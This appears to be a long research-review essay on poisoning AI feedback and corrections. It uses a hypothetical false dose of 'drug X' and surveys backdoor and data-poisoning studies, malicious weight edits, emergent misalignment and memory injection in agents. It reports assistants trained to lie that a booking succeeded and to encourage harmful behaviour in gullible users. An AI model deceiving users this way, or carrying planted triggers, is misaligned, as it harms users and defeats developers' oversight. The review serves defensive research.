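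An easier option for a patient attacker is to answer honestly for a while. Suppose the developer estimates p as (right answers + 1)/(all answers + 2), a common formula that keeps a short perfect record from counting as certainty. An account with 98 right answers out of 98 then has p = 0.99 and a weight of 4.60. That is more than the combined weight of eleven people who are each right 60% of the time (4.46), and the attacker may have earned it on questions that almost anyone could answer.

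If the account lies about drug X and the developer finds out, its weight falls only to 3.90, which still outweighs nine of those people. The developer would have to catch ten lies before the weight fell to 2.20. It could instead ban the account after one serious lie, but the lie would already have had its effect. The person who hid a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, had first made useful contributions for about two years.

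### Limiting what an account can do before it has earned trust

A banned attacker can return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. New accounts therefore have to start with little influence for bans to work. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites Friedman and Resnick's result that when pseudonyms are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because most of them may be honest.

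*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) formalizes this distrust with an influence limiter, designed for systems that predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Suppose such a system predicts whether a reader will find an answer about drug X accurate. When the reader gives her own verdict, the system gives credit to raters whose ratings moved the prediction toward that verdict and takes credit from those whose ratings moved it away.

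Before counting a rating, the system limits its effect so that it can do no more damage than the rater's credit plus a small allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the developer wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the developer will tolerate. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and n accounts can do at most c. The bound holds even if there are very few honest raters.

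The drawback is that the system ignores part of what honest newcomers know. In a simplified version, c = 1, full influence needs an allowance of 1, and each good rating doubles a rater's allowance. If the developer plans for 100 fake accounts, a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01 and reaches full influence after seven good ratings. If the developer plans for a million, a newcomer needs 20. This is why the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c.

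Resnick and Sami also proved that no design can avoid a loss of this order, because nobody can reliably distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser until both have rated many things. A system that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone. Prost simulated another design, which scores each author by the weakest of several signals, and found a similar drawback. Networks of fake accounts lost rank, but the ranking of honest accounts also followed quality less closely.

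The limiter's guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker may still be able to distort later predictions. The guarantee also requires a reliable verdict at some point. Film viewers can provide one because they know what they enjoyed, but most patients can't tell whether a dose was right. Similarly, Prost's simulated community rarely settled criticisms because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

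### A few trusted judgements

Developers can supply some of the verdicts themselves. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider n workers who rate n items. A share α of the workers is reliable, and the others may do anything, including conspire. The manager checks a small number of items personally and wants to select nearly all the good ones, with at most a share ε of bad ones among them. If β is the share of items that are good, this is possible with roughly

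$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per worker} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ratings by the manager,}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on n, and α can be less than one half.

The intuition is that reliable workers tend to agree with one another. Attackers can imitate this by agreeing among themselves, but if a fifth of the workers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The votes alone can't show which group to believe, but the manager's own ratings can.

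If a fifth of the workers are reliable, half the items are good and 10% errors are allowed, the theorem's formulas require 200 ratings from the manager but 2.5 million from each worker. Real data may need far fewer, since the theorem covers the worst case, but no member of the public will give anywhere near 2.5 million ratings. An attacker who doubles the number of accounts by adding fake ones halves α, the fraction of workers who are reliable, which multiplies the ratings needed from each worker by eight.

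The manager's judgements must also be correct, and contributors must not be able to tell which items the manager will check. An attacker who recognised those items would answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Where no trusted answer is available, a developer could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward dishonesty. In an example from Loiseau's slides, adapted here to an assistant's answers, half of the answers are good. A rater gets a favourable impression of 85% of the good answers and 45% of the bad ones. When one rater's impression is unfavourable, there is still a 54% chance that the next rater's will be favourable, so a rater paid only for agreement does better by falsely reporting a favourable impression.

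Peer prediction corrects for this by turning each report into a forecast of what another rater will say. A favourable report becomes a forecast of 71% that the other report is favourable, and an unfavourable one becomes a forecast of 54%. The rater's penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. If the other rater is honest, a rater with an unfavourable impression now does better by reporting it truthfully (an expected penalty of 0.69) than by lying (0.76).

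The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If every rater always reports a favourable impression, each receives a penalty of only 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 when everyone is honest, and no rater gains by being the only one to deviate. Loiseau's slides describe such outcomes as less likely. That seems fair for strangers who can't communicate, but an attacker with 50 accounts can coordinate them perfectly. A system can instead look for agreement between people who usually disagree, a method called bridging.

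Peer prediction is therefore better suited to careless raters, who may try harder if they earn something for accuracy. Losing a few points will not deter a hostile manufacturer.

### One account per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a more direct remedy for fake accounts. A personhood credential lets people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The cryptography gives the holder a separate pseudonym on each website, so a site can recognise a returning user, but websites can't link a person's pseudonyms to trace them. With a single issuer, someone banned from a website could not return under a new name. If a website accepts several issuers, each person may have a few accounts, but not thousands.

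Partial versions of such a credential exist. World, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. Only a small share of internet users hold one, so a developer who required it today would exclude most of the people who might report a wrong dose.

Even universal credentials would limit only the number of accounts. Ramji and colleagues make this point about markets, where a credential certifies who a provider is but not the quality of its service. Similarly, a nurse with a credential can still be careless. An attacker can also recruit real people. Resnick and Sami mention a side market in votes on Digg, a site where users ranked news articles. At an invented price of $5 per vote, the 401 votes needed to reverse the result on drug X would cost about $2,000, and the approval of five reviewers for a binding fix would cost $25.

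### When one betrayal is enough

A standard model of repeated dealings shows why reputation protects ratings better than binding fixes. In the version in Loiseau's slides, each honest round is worth 1 to a participant. Betrayal is worth 2, but the participant then gets nothing in later rounds. If people value each round at δ times the one before, a good reputation is worth

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

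Honesty is worthwhile if this is at least 2, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. More generally, reputation deters only betrayals that are worth less than the reputation. For somebody with δ = 0.99, a reputation is worth 100 honest rounds.

A single dishonest vote on drug X is worth very little, so an attacker has to vote dishonestly many times and may lose influence along the way. But one false binding fix could easily be worth more than 100 rounds of good behaviour. Somebody hired to insert a single false dose has no interest in later rounds, so no reputation system can deter them by threatening to exclude them from those rounds.

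The guarantees for ratings have the same gap, because they limit totals or averages. A 1% limit on bad items still allows 100 false fixes in a list of 10,000 accepted ones, and an attacker would choose the most dangerous. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user over many interactions, but honest users may still suffer some losses. That is acceptable when each loss is small.

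The influence limiter likewise lets a rater use credit from many small improvements to make one large error. A developer could adapt it by measuring credit in harm prevented, so that 500 spelling corrections would not entitle anyone to change a dose. Very few honest people would then earn enough credit to do so, and the developer would still need evidence of how much harm each correction had prevented.

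It may be easier to reduce what a contributor gains from each betrayal. A developer can apply a new fix to only 1% of conversations while somebody checks it. In the earlier invented example, a false dose of drug X caused 60 injuries in three days. At 1% of conversations, the expected number would be 0.6. But the other 99% of patients who asked would also have to wait for a true correction.

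## Experiments on poisoned ratings

The calculations about drug X assumed that training turns votes into behaviour exactly as the formulas describe. Researchers have tested this assumption with data poisoning, which means changing a system's behaviour by placing chosen items in its training data. The first experiments gave attackers far more power than a patient with a thumbs-down button has, and later experiments removed most of that power.

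### Attackers inside the rating process

One fairly modest goal is to make a model long-winded. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels on selected comparisons to favour longer answers. The trained model gave longer answers, which use more of the developer's computing power, and remained as safe as before. In a variant of the attack, it did so only when the question contained a particular word. Researchers call such a word a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

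Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, had earlier tried to plant a much more dangerous backdoor, a secret word that would make an assistant obey any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator, who writes test questions for the developer and judges the answers. Whenever the secret word is present, the annotator marks the more harmful answer as better.

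Poisoning a small share of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on clean data, gave the safer answer the higher score 73% of the time. After the researchers poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset, it did so only 42.5% of the time when the secret word was present. But assistants trained with such reward models still behaved safely, and the backdoor appeared in them only when the researchers poisoned about 5% of the comparisons.

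Rando and Tramèr offer two explanations for why reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to poison. Annotators do not control which answers the assistant tries during reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores those answers without them. Training also has to tolerate errors in human judgements, because honest annotators often disagree. An attack on DPO does not have to get past a separate reward model. An attacker can make a DPO-trained model produce harmful answers by poisoning only 0.5% of the data, if they pick the most influential comparisons.

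The attack needed about the same share of poisoned ratings to work on an assistant with 13 billion parameters as on one with 7 billion. It needed a smaller share when its goal was narrower. When the researchers poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was enough, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. Corrupting an assistant's answers about a single medicine would presumably also take fewer poisoned ratings than corrupting all its answers.

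In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used no trigger. They wanted a model to mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, when it answered ordinary questions. They added their own comparisons to two public datasets. The first, which takes its preferences from Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes, had 349,000 comparisons, and they added 3,500, or 1%. The second had 44,000, and they added 2,000.

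The assistant then went through three rounds of training. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every question and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. A planted preference tends to grow this way because an answer with the wanted mention can be selected even if it appears only once among the 32. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the wanted mention kept rising and reached at least 10%. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded.

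With the smaller dataset, all six attempts to plant praise led to a favourable mention in at least 95% of answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the subject, which would make the manipulation hard to hide. Criticism was much harder to plant. An attempt to turn the model against the drug company Pfizer with the same dataset produced an unfavourable mention in only 0.6% of answers. This does not prove that a rival of the company that makes drug X would fail, because the test counted unprompted mentions, and the rival needs the assistant to be negative only when a patient asks about the drug.

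*PoisonBench* (2024) made such attacks a standard test, with one task that inserts chosen content and another that damages a quality such as helpfulness. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) summarise its findings in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* The poison's effect was log-linear, which normally means that each doubling of the poison adds about the same amount of harm, so the first few bad comparisons matter most. The backdoors also responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training, which makes them harder to find by searching for one fixed word.

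### An attacker who can only ask and vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that questions and votes from the public are enough to change which statements a small model prefers as true, even though the public cannot write the model's answers or edit its dataset. Developers have widely regarded such votes as low-risk.

A vote can only support something the model has already written, so the attacker needs the model to produce the false statement first. If the assistant never gives 1,000 mg as the dose of drug X, nobody can approve that answer. But a language model's answers vary, because it picks each word at random from more and less probable options. A user can also word a question so that a false statement becomes one of the likely replies. The attacker then approves the false replies and disapproves of the true ones.

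A simplified calculation shows why the variation matters. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true answer otherwise. Suppose also that each vote shifts the odds towards the false answer, measured as a logarithm, in proportion to how improbable the answer was before the vote. An approved false answer then produces a shift of 1 − p, and a disapproved true answer produces a shift of p. Since these answers come up with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average shift per vote is

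$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

The average shift is largest, at 0.5, when the model gives each answer half the time. If the model gives the false answer only 1% of the time, the average shift is 0.02, so the attacker needs about 25 times as many votes for the same effect. If the model always gives the same answer, the votes have no effect. KTO, which learns from single votes, follows a more complicated formula, but Hillel and colleagues make the same general point about it.

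The change then has to spread from the attacker's conversations to everyone else's. An approving vote makes every word of the answer more probable, including the words that state the false fact. The model also uses the same weights to answer ordinary questions about the subject, so part of the change carries over to those answers.

Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. They assembled 200 poisoned examples themselves to imitate one user's record of questions and votes. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. In a separate check, Zephyr produced the false statements 68% of the time when a user asked for them in this way, compared with 47% for a Qwen model of similar size and 43% for GPT-5.

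In the main test, the false fact was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Before training, the model chose this claim over the truth in 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's messages had also contained the plain question that other people would later ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

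A result of 51% is about what chance would produce, since a model that picked between two options at random would be wrong half the time. The votes had removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a firm preference for the falsehood. The figure was 97% when the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the training data, where the attacker could put the false answer right next to the plain question.

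The other tests used more realistic material. Fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, rose from 34% to 81% of two-choice answers. The high starting figure shows that the model was already unreliable on the subject. Insecure code, which connected to a website without checking the site's identity and so let an outsider intercept the data, reached 53%.

Most of the effect seen on multiple-choice questions disappeared on open questions, which are the kind patients ask. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model went back to its old kind of answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the open answers contained the falsehood. The conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives similarly low figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the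 fake news.

Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already shows than to replace something it has learned. If they are right, a group of voters would find it hard to teach the assistant a wrong dose of drug X, but might well teach it to leave out a warning that it already sometimes omits.

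The choice of training method also mattered. The paper reports that after training with DPO, the false claim appeared in 11% of two-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, which seems overstated because KTO reached 51% to 65%. The DPO result does show that the weakness isn't limited to KTO.

In two-choice tests, fake news still reached 73% when the researchers diluted 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. They tried only a limited set of examples and acknowledge that the attack's success may depend on the task and the content.

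Zephyr is also far smaller than the models behind today's assistants. Companies may have safeguards that the researchers could not examine, and the paper reports no attack on a commercial product. The result is best read as evidence that votes can introduce false facts into a model, but it is only weak evidence of how easily this would happen in ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Whether the number or the share matters

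Hillel and colleagues believe their attack depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, since adding clean feedback did little to weaken it. If they are right, a company with a million votes can't assume that an attack that worked with a 10% share of a smaller dataset would need about 100,000 votes to succeed.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from pretraining, the stage before anyone rates a model's answers, when the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

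A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. So an attacker does not have to write more documents as models grow, and has more public text to hide them in.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The backdoor in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. This held for both an open Llama model and GPT-3.5, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

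These experiments don't show that 250 votes can change the dose of drug X, because the attacker in them writes whole documents, averaging about 1,700 word fragments, whereas a voter adds one judgement about a text that the model wrote. Yang and colleagues also note that a preference affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward would. The experiment with the secret word supports this, since 212 poisoned comparisons damaged the reward model but the damage didn't carry over to the assistant.

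The trigger phrase makes an even bigger difference. Honest text almost never contains it, so no amount of clean data contradicts the backdoor. The same is true of the wag, the invented animal in *LLM Hypnosis*, because no ordinary user had voted on what it is. If 1,000 people have already voted on the dose of Drug X, however, their votes count directly against the attacker's, which is why the attacker needed 401 votes in the earlier calculation.

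The two findings are therefore compatible. The attacker's share of the votes should matter on a question that honest people also vote on, while only the number of votes the attacker casts should matter on a question they ignore. A rare medicine looks much like a trigger phrase in this respect. However, neither Souly's group nor Hillel's tested hostile votes against honest votes on the same question, so this explanation lacks direct experimental support.

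Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion about their own attack: the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Training the assistant for two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed it to more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, because repeating examples is not the same as adding new ones. They also did not vary the amount of clean data independently of the poison.

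Another open question is how long the effects of poisoning last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The effects of poisoned votes may last longer because votes enter late in training, so less clean training follows them.

### When a few users approve of harmful answers

Raters can teach a model harmful behaviour without intending to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users played by other language models. None of these users attacked the system, but some approved of answers that pleased them at the time and harmed them later.

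In one scenario, users asked an assistant to book a flight, and the booking system returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to vote against answers that mentioned the error, and after training the assistant would claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it supported them. The chatbot began to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

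In reality, not everyone votes like this, so the researchers ran the therapy scenario again with only 2% of users easy to manipulate and the other 98% rewarding sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from clues about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in conversations with them. The problem hardly diminished as their share of users fell.

This gets around the protection that a large honest majority gave drug X. The 700-to-300 calculation treats all the votes as answers to one question, but a model that can tell its users apart can learn a separate answer for each kind of user. Suppose most patients approve of the correct dose, while a few who want a stronger effect approve of a higher one. If those few write in a recognisable way, their votes alone in effect decide how the assistant answers them. Hostile users could exploit this, for example by all claiming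 to belong to the same small group of patients.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate. The model's written reasoning did little to expose it either, because when Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers had another AI model write each vulnerable user's background and told it to imply that the person was gullible, although the effect persisted when they left such descriptions out. They also concede that one of their four scenarios, in which users feel good after following harmful advice and reward the assistant for it, is unrealistic. Still, the flattering GPT-4o update suggests that real votes can contribute to a milder version of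 the same problem.

### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence against data poisoning is to search the data for suspicious items. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider this ineffective against their attack, because the planted answers closely resembled the genuine ones in wording and meaning. Using a smaller reward model did not help either.

A more promising approach is to train the reward model on data from a different source than the examples the assistant learns to write from. When Baumgärtner's group used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned assistant's answers, it seldom chose those with the planted mention until most of the answers contained it. However, the developer needs a second, trustworthy set of comparisons, which is expensive because people have to produce it. The test was also only an approximation, since the researchers did not train the assistant on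 the clean model's choices.

Williams and colleagues tried diluting the users' votes with standard safety data. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on the tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who trusted those scores would have thought the defence was working.

The experiments also used a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but it discarded a large part of the training data and had side effects. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about the flight and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to notice. In the therapy scenario, the second model could detect most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline conversations that remained were enough to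 make the assistant harmful.

That result complicates any plan to have an AI model screen public votes. Even if the model judges each conversation correctly, training can go wrong when slightly worse answers consistently receive more approval than slightly better ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to examine patterns across many votes as well as individual votes.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not say why. The extra training takes computing time, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether the backdoor has gone.

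A more drastic option is to stop using outside judgements. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can do this. The model writes several answers to each question, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that score above the rest of the group. Outsiders don't vote, so they can't corrupt the training that way, but an attacker could still do so if untrusted computers generate the answers.

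GRPO in this form works only where a rule is enough to identify a good answer. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but cannot establish the right dose of a new medicine. Without outside votes, the developer would also lose the honest nurse's report that the dose of drug X was wrong.

Rando and Tramèr mention a less drastic change, having one person write the question and another judge the answers, but they did not test it. This should make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* much harder, because that attack needs the same user to do both. An attacker with many accounts might still sometimes fill both roles. In a public assistant, the change would also mean showing one user's conversations to another, which many people would object to when the subject is their health. The developer could pay its own staff to judge the answers instead, but the main attraction of user votes is that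 they are free.

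## Experiments on poisoned edits, stored corrections and rules

An attacker who uses ratings needs many votes, but one who submits a false binding fix needs it to be accepted only once. Researchers usually study such fixes by giving the attacker the power to edit a model or write to its memory, and then measuring the damage. They therefore learn a lot about what a bad fix does but little about how often one would be accepted.

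### False facts written into the weights

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues edited false statements into five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were commonsense claims, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and others used specialist terms from fields such as medicine and chemistry. After edits with ROME, which changes a single fact in a model's weights, Llama 3 gave the false commonsense answer to 90% of direct questions, up from 1% before. It also gave the false answer to 70% of reworded questions and 72% of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

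Specialist claims were harder to plant, and the same three figures for them were 52%, 47% and 29%. A false dose of drug X is more like these claims, so a patient who used the medicine's brand name might still get the right dose. If the edit were a true correction instead, the same patient might still get the wrong dose.

Putting the false statement in the prompt instead of editing the weights usually worked better. Four of the five models then gave the false answer to at least 94% of direct questions about commonsense claims and at least 88% of those about specialist claims. When the researchers used ROME or a small amount of fine-tuning to write one sexist sentence into Llama 3, the model's answers became more biased on unrelated questions about gender and on most other subjects they tested, including race and religion. The same sentence in the prompt had much less effect on other answers.

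Editing barely changed Llama 3's scores on four standard tests. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 62.4% to 61.1% after a false edit, and to 59.9% after edits that corrected genuine mistakes. The other three scores moved by less than one point. One of those tests, in arithmetic, may have been too easy to reveal damage, since the model got 99.6% right before editing.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared more editing methods. ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights, IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, and WISE keeps it in a separate memory that the model consults when a question seems related. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

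| Method | False answer to a direct question | False answer when the question uses related wording | Unrelated answers left unchanged | Multi-step answers that follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 56% | 41% | 18% |
| MEMIT | 99% | 56% | 42% | 16% |
| IKE | 87% | 76% | 55% | 46% |
| WISE | 100% | 96% | 100% | 38% |

With ROME, fewer than half of the unrelated answers stayed the same, yet Mao and colleagues also report that general test scores barely changed. Both findings could be true if most of the damage is to facts close to the edited one, which a general test has few questions about. WISE did no measurable damage to other answers. Honest developers want this, but it would also help an attacker, because there would be no other errors to make anyone suspicious.

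The last column covers questions that combine the edited fact with others. If someone plants a false dose of drug X, the assistant may still use the old dose to work out how many tablets a patient needs for a week. Before any editing, 13% to 17% of answers to these questions already matched the edit, and ROME and MEMIT barely raised that share. Methods designed for multi-step questions did better. The best reached 70% with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, but fell to 46% when the researchers loaded all 3,000 edits at once.

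Models used edits in multi-step answers more often when the edits reflected real changes in the world than when they were invented. With ROME on Llama 3, 46% of multi-step answers followed from the real changes and 21% from the invented ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that models absorb plausible edits more easily, though the models may have learned some of the real changes in training. If the conclusion is right, a false dose that looked like a revised guideline might affect more answers.

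Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, explain how an edit can be even more precise. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text so far as a vector with thousands of components. Their method stores the direction of the vector for the one prompt that needs correcting. In simplified form, with both vectors scaled to length 1, the correction switches on only if

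$$w \cdot x > \theta$$

where w is the stored vector, x is the vector for the current prompt and θ is a threshold. Below the threshold the correction adds nothing, so the model behaves as before. Vectors for unrelated prompts rarely point in nearly the same direction when there are many directions available, and the paper proves that the risk of an accidental match depends on how many directions the model really uses.

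In one version, each correction has its own row and column in an added block of weights, so a developer can remove a correction by deleting its row and column. The developer can also compare the stored vectors to find corrections that would trigger each other. ROME does not keep corrections separate in this way, because it alters a matrix that every input passes through.

This precision means that a correction tied to one prompt does not help a patient who asks the same thing in different words. It also makes a hostile edit extremely hard to find by testing, because a tester would have to come close to the exact prompt.

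Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider downloadable models the greatest danger. Anyone can edit an open model and share it again under a similar name, and the sites that host models don't check whether the stated training produced the weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude control their own weights, so an attacker there would have to be an insider. A member of the public who submits a dose has less power than the attacker in any of these experiments, because the developer chooses how to enforce whatever fact they submit.

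### Damage from honest edits

A true correction can also harm a model if the model doesn't make the other changes that should follow from it. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. For example, if a developer lowers the stored dose of drug X but the assistant keeps recommending the old number of tablets, the patient gets contradictory answers.

A single edit occasionally ruins the whole model. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which one ROME edit left a model unable to predict ordinary text. Researchers traced such failures to the division in ROME's formula. The original code calculated the subject's key in two slightly different ways, and for some subjects the divisor was close to zero, which made the change to the weights enormous. A corrected version avoids these collapses. With the original code, a careless contributor could have caused one by submitting a true fact.

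A long series of edits degrades a model more slowly. With ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually forgets earlier edits and eventually becomes unusable. Safety declines sooner. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that with most methods even dozens of edits made a model less safe, and concluded that the methods then available were impractical for real products.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this decline. It takes a sample of knowledge to protect and allows only changes that leave the sample's values as they were. If K₀ holds the protected keys, Δ is the planned change and P is a projection that removes any part of the change that would affect those keys, then

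$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

In the small example used earlier for ROME, the row (10, 20) held the doses of drugs X and Y in mg. Raising drug X to 100 mg also raised a third drug, whose key is halfway between theirs, from 15 mg to 60 mg. If the developer protects the third drug, the only permitted change gives the row (100, −70). This keeps the third drug at 15 mg but changes drug Y, which the developer did not protect, from 20 mg to −70 mg.

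Real models have thousands of dimensions, so a change can usually be made in a harmless direction. In Fang's experiments, models edited this way still worked after 2,000 edits, when those edited with older methods had largely stopped working. But the guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and facts about rare medicines are the most likely to be missing from the sample. AlphaEdit also makes false edits more durable, because it protects a model's general abilities whether or not the new fact is true.

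### When a narrow lesson spreads

A developer could also enforce a correction by fine-tuning the model on examples of the right answer. Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in general, shows that this method gives the developer the least control over scope.

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant wrote the same code. Apparently the model had learned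 something about the kind of assistant that deceives its users, as well as how to write the code.

Training on bad medical advice can produce the same result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on such advice and found misaligned answers on other subjects up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models as small as 500 million parameters. In follow-up work, they confined the bad advice to medicine by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects, but general misalignment was easier for the model to learn.

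These experiments used thousands of bad examples, so they do not show that one false dose would corrupt an assistant. A developer who trained a model on a large batch of public corrections would be closer to the conditions in which the effect occurs. Youssef and colleagues also cite some evidence from single edits, in which researchers used ROME to write an unethical answer into a model and the model then gave more unethical answers on other topics.

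OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples largely restored a model that had become misaligned in this way. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the people who approved a correction about medicine may not think to test what the assistant tells users about money or violence. If the same false dose had been stored in an override table, it could not have changed those answers.

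### Corrections that the system looks up

Systems that store corrections outside the model avoid this spread, but they must determine when each correction applies. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, FBNet, which corrects plans for everyday tasks. In one plan, for a trip to see an alligator, the model had allowed the steps "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" in either order. A user commented, "Get in a car before driving." FBNet stores the comment with the faulty plan. If a later plan is similar enough to a stored one, a second model turns the old comment into a specific change to the new plan, such as adding a step or swapping two.

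The second model produced exactly the expected repair 38% of the time with the right comment, 3.5% with no comment and 3% with an irrelevant one. Tandon and colleagues conclude that no feedback is better than misleading feedback, but the difference was only half a percentage point because the model nearly always failed without help. Misleading feedback could do far more harm to an assistant that already gives the right dose. Tandon and colleagues also warn that hostile or incorrect comments could pollute the memory.

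*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, the 2022 paper that proposed rules of the form "if c, then q", uses a softer way of applying a fix. The system estimates the probability g that the condition c holds, and mixes two predictions accordingly:

$$P(\text{answer}) = g\,P_{\text{patch}}(\text{answer}) + (1-g)\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the model gives the right dose of drug X 99% of the time, and someone adds a patch with a false dose. If g is 0.9 and the patched prediction is always wrong, the assistant gives the right dose only 9.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.99). On a question that only resembles the patched one, g might be 0.2, and the assistant would still give the right answer about 79% of the time. The damage from misjudging a patch's scope therefore grows with g, whereas a strict rule would apply either in full or not at all.

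AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases, often write their own memories. An agent may save a user's preference from one conversation and use it weeks later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five such memory systems by placing one malicious instruction in something the agent read, such as an email, and tracking it through later tasks. With the GPT-5.6 Luna model, four of the systems stored some form of the instruction at least 97% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, did so 61% of the time, possibly because it extracts separate facts from a session and drops the rest.

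Storing the instruction did not guarantee that the agents would use it. They retrieved it in 33% to 90% of later tasks, depending on the system, and carried it out in 8% to 21%. When another AI model had refined the wording for each system, they carried it out in 9% to 46%. An entry in an agent's memory is less binding than one in an override table, because the agent reads it alongside other information and may ignore it.

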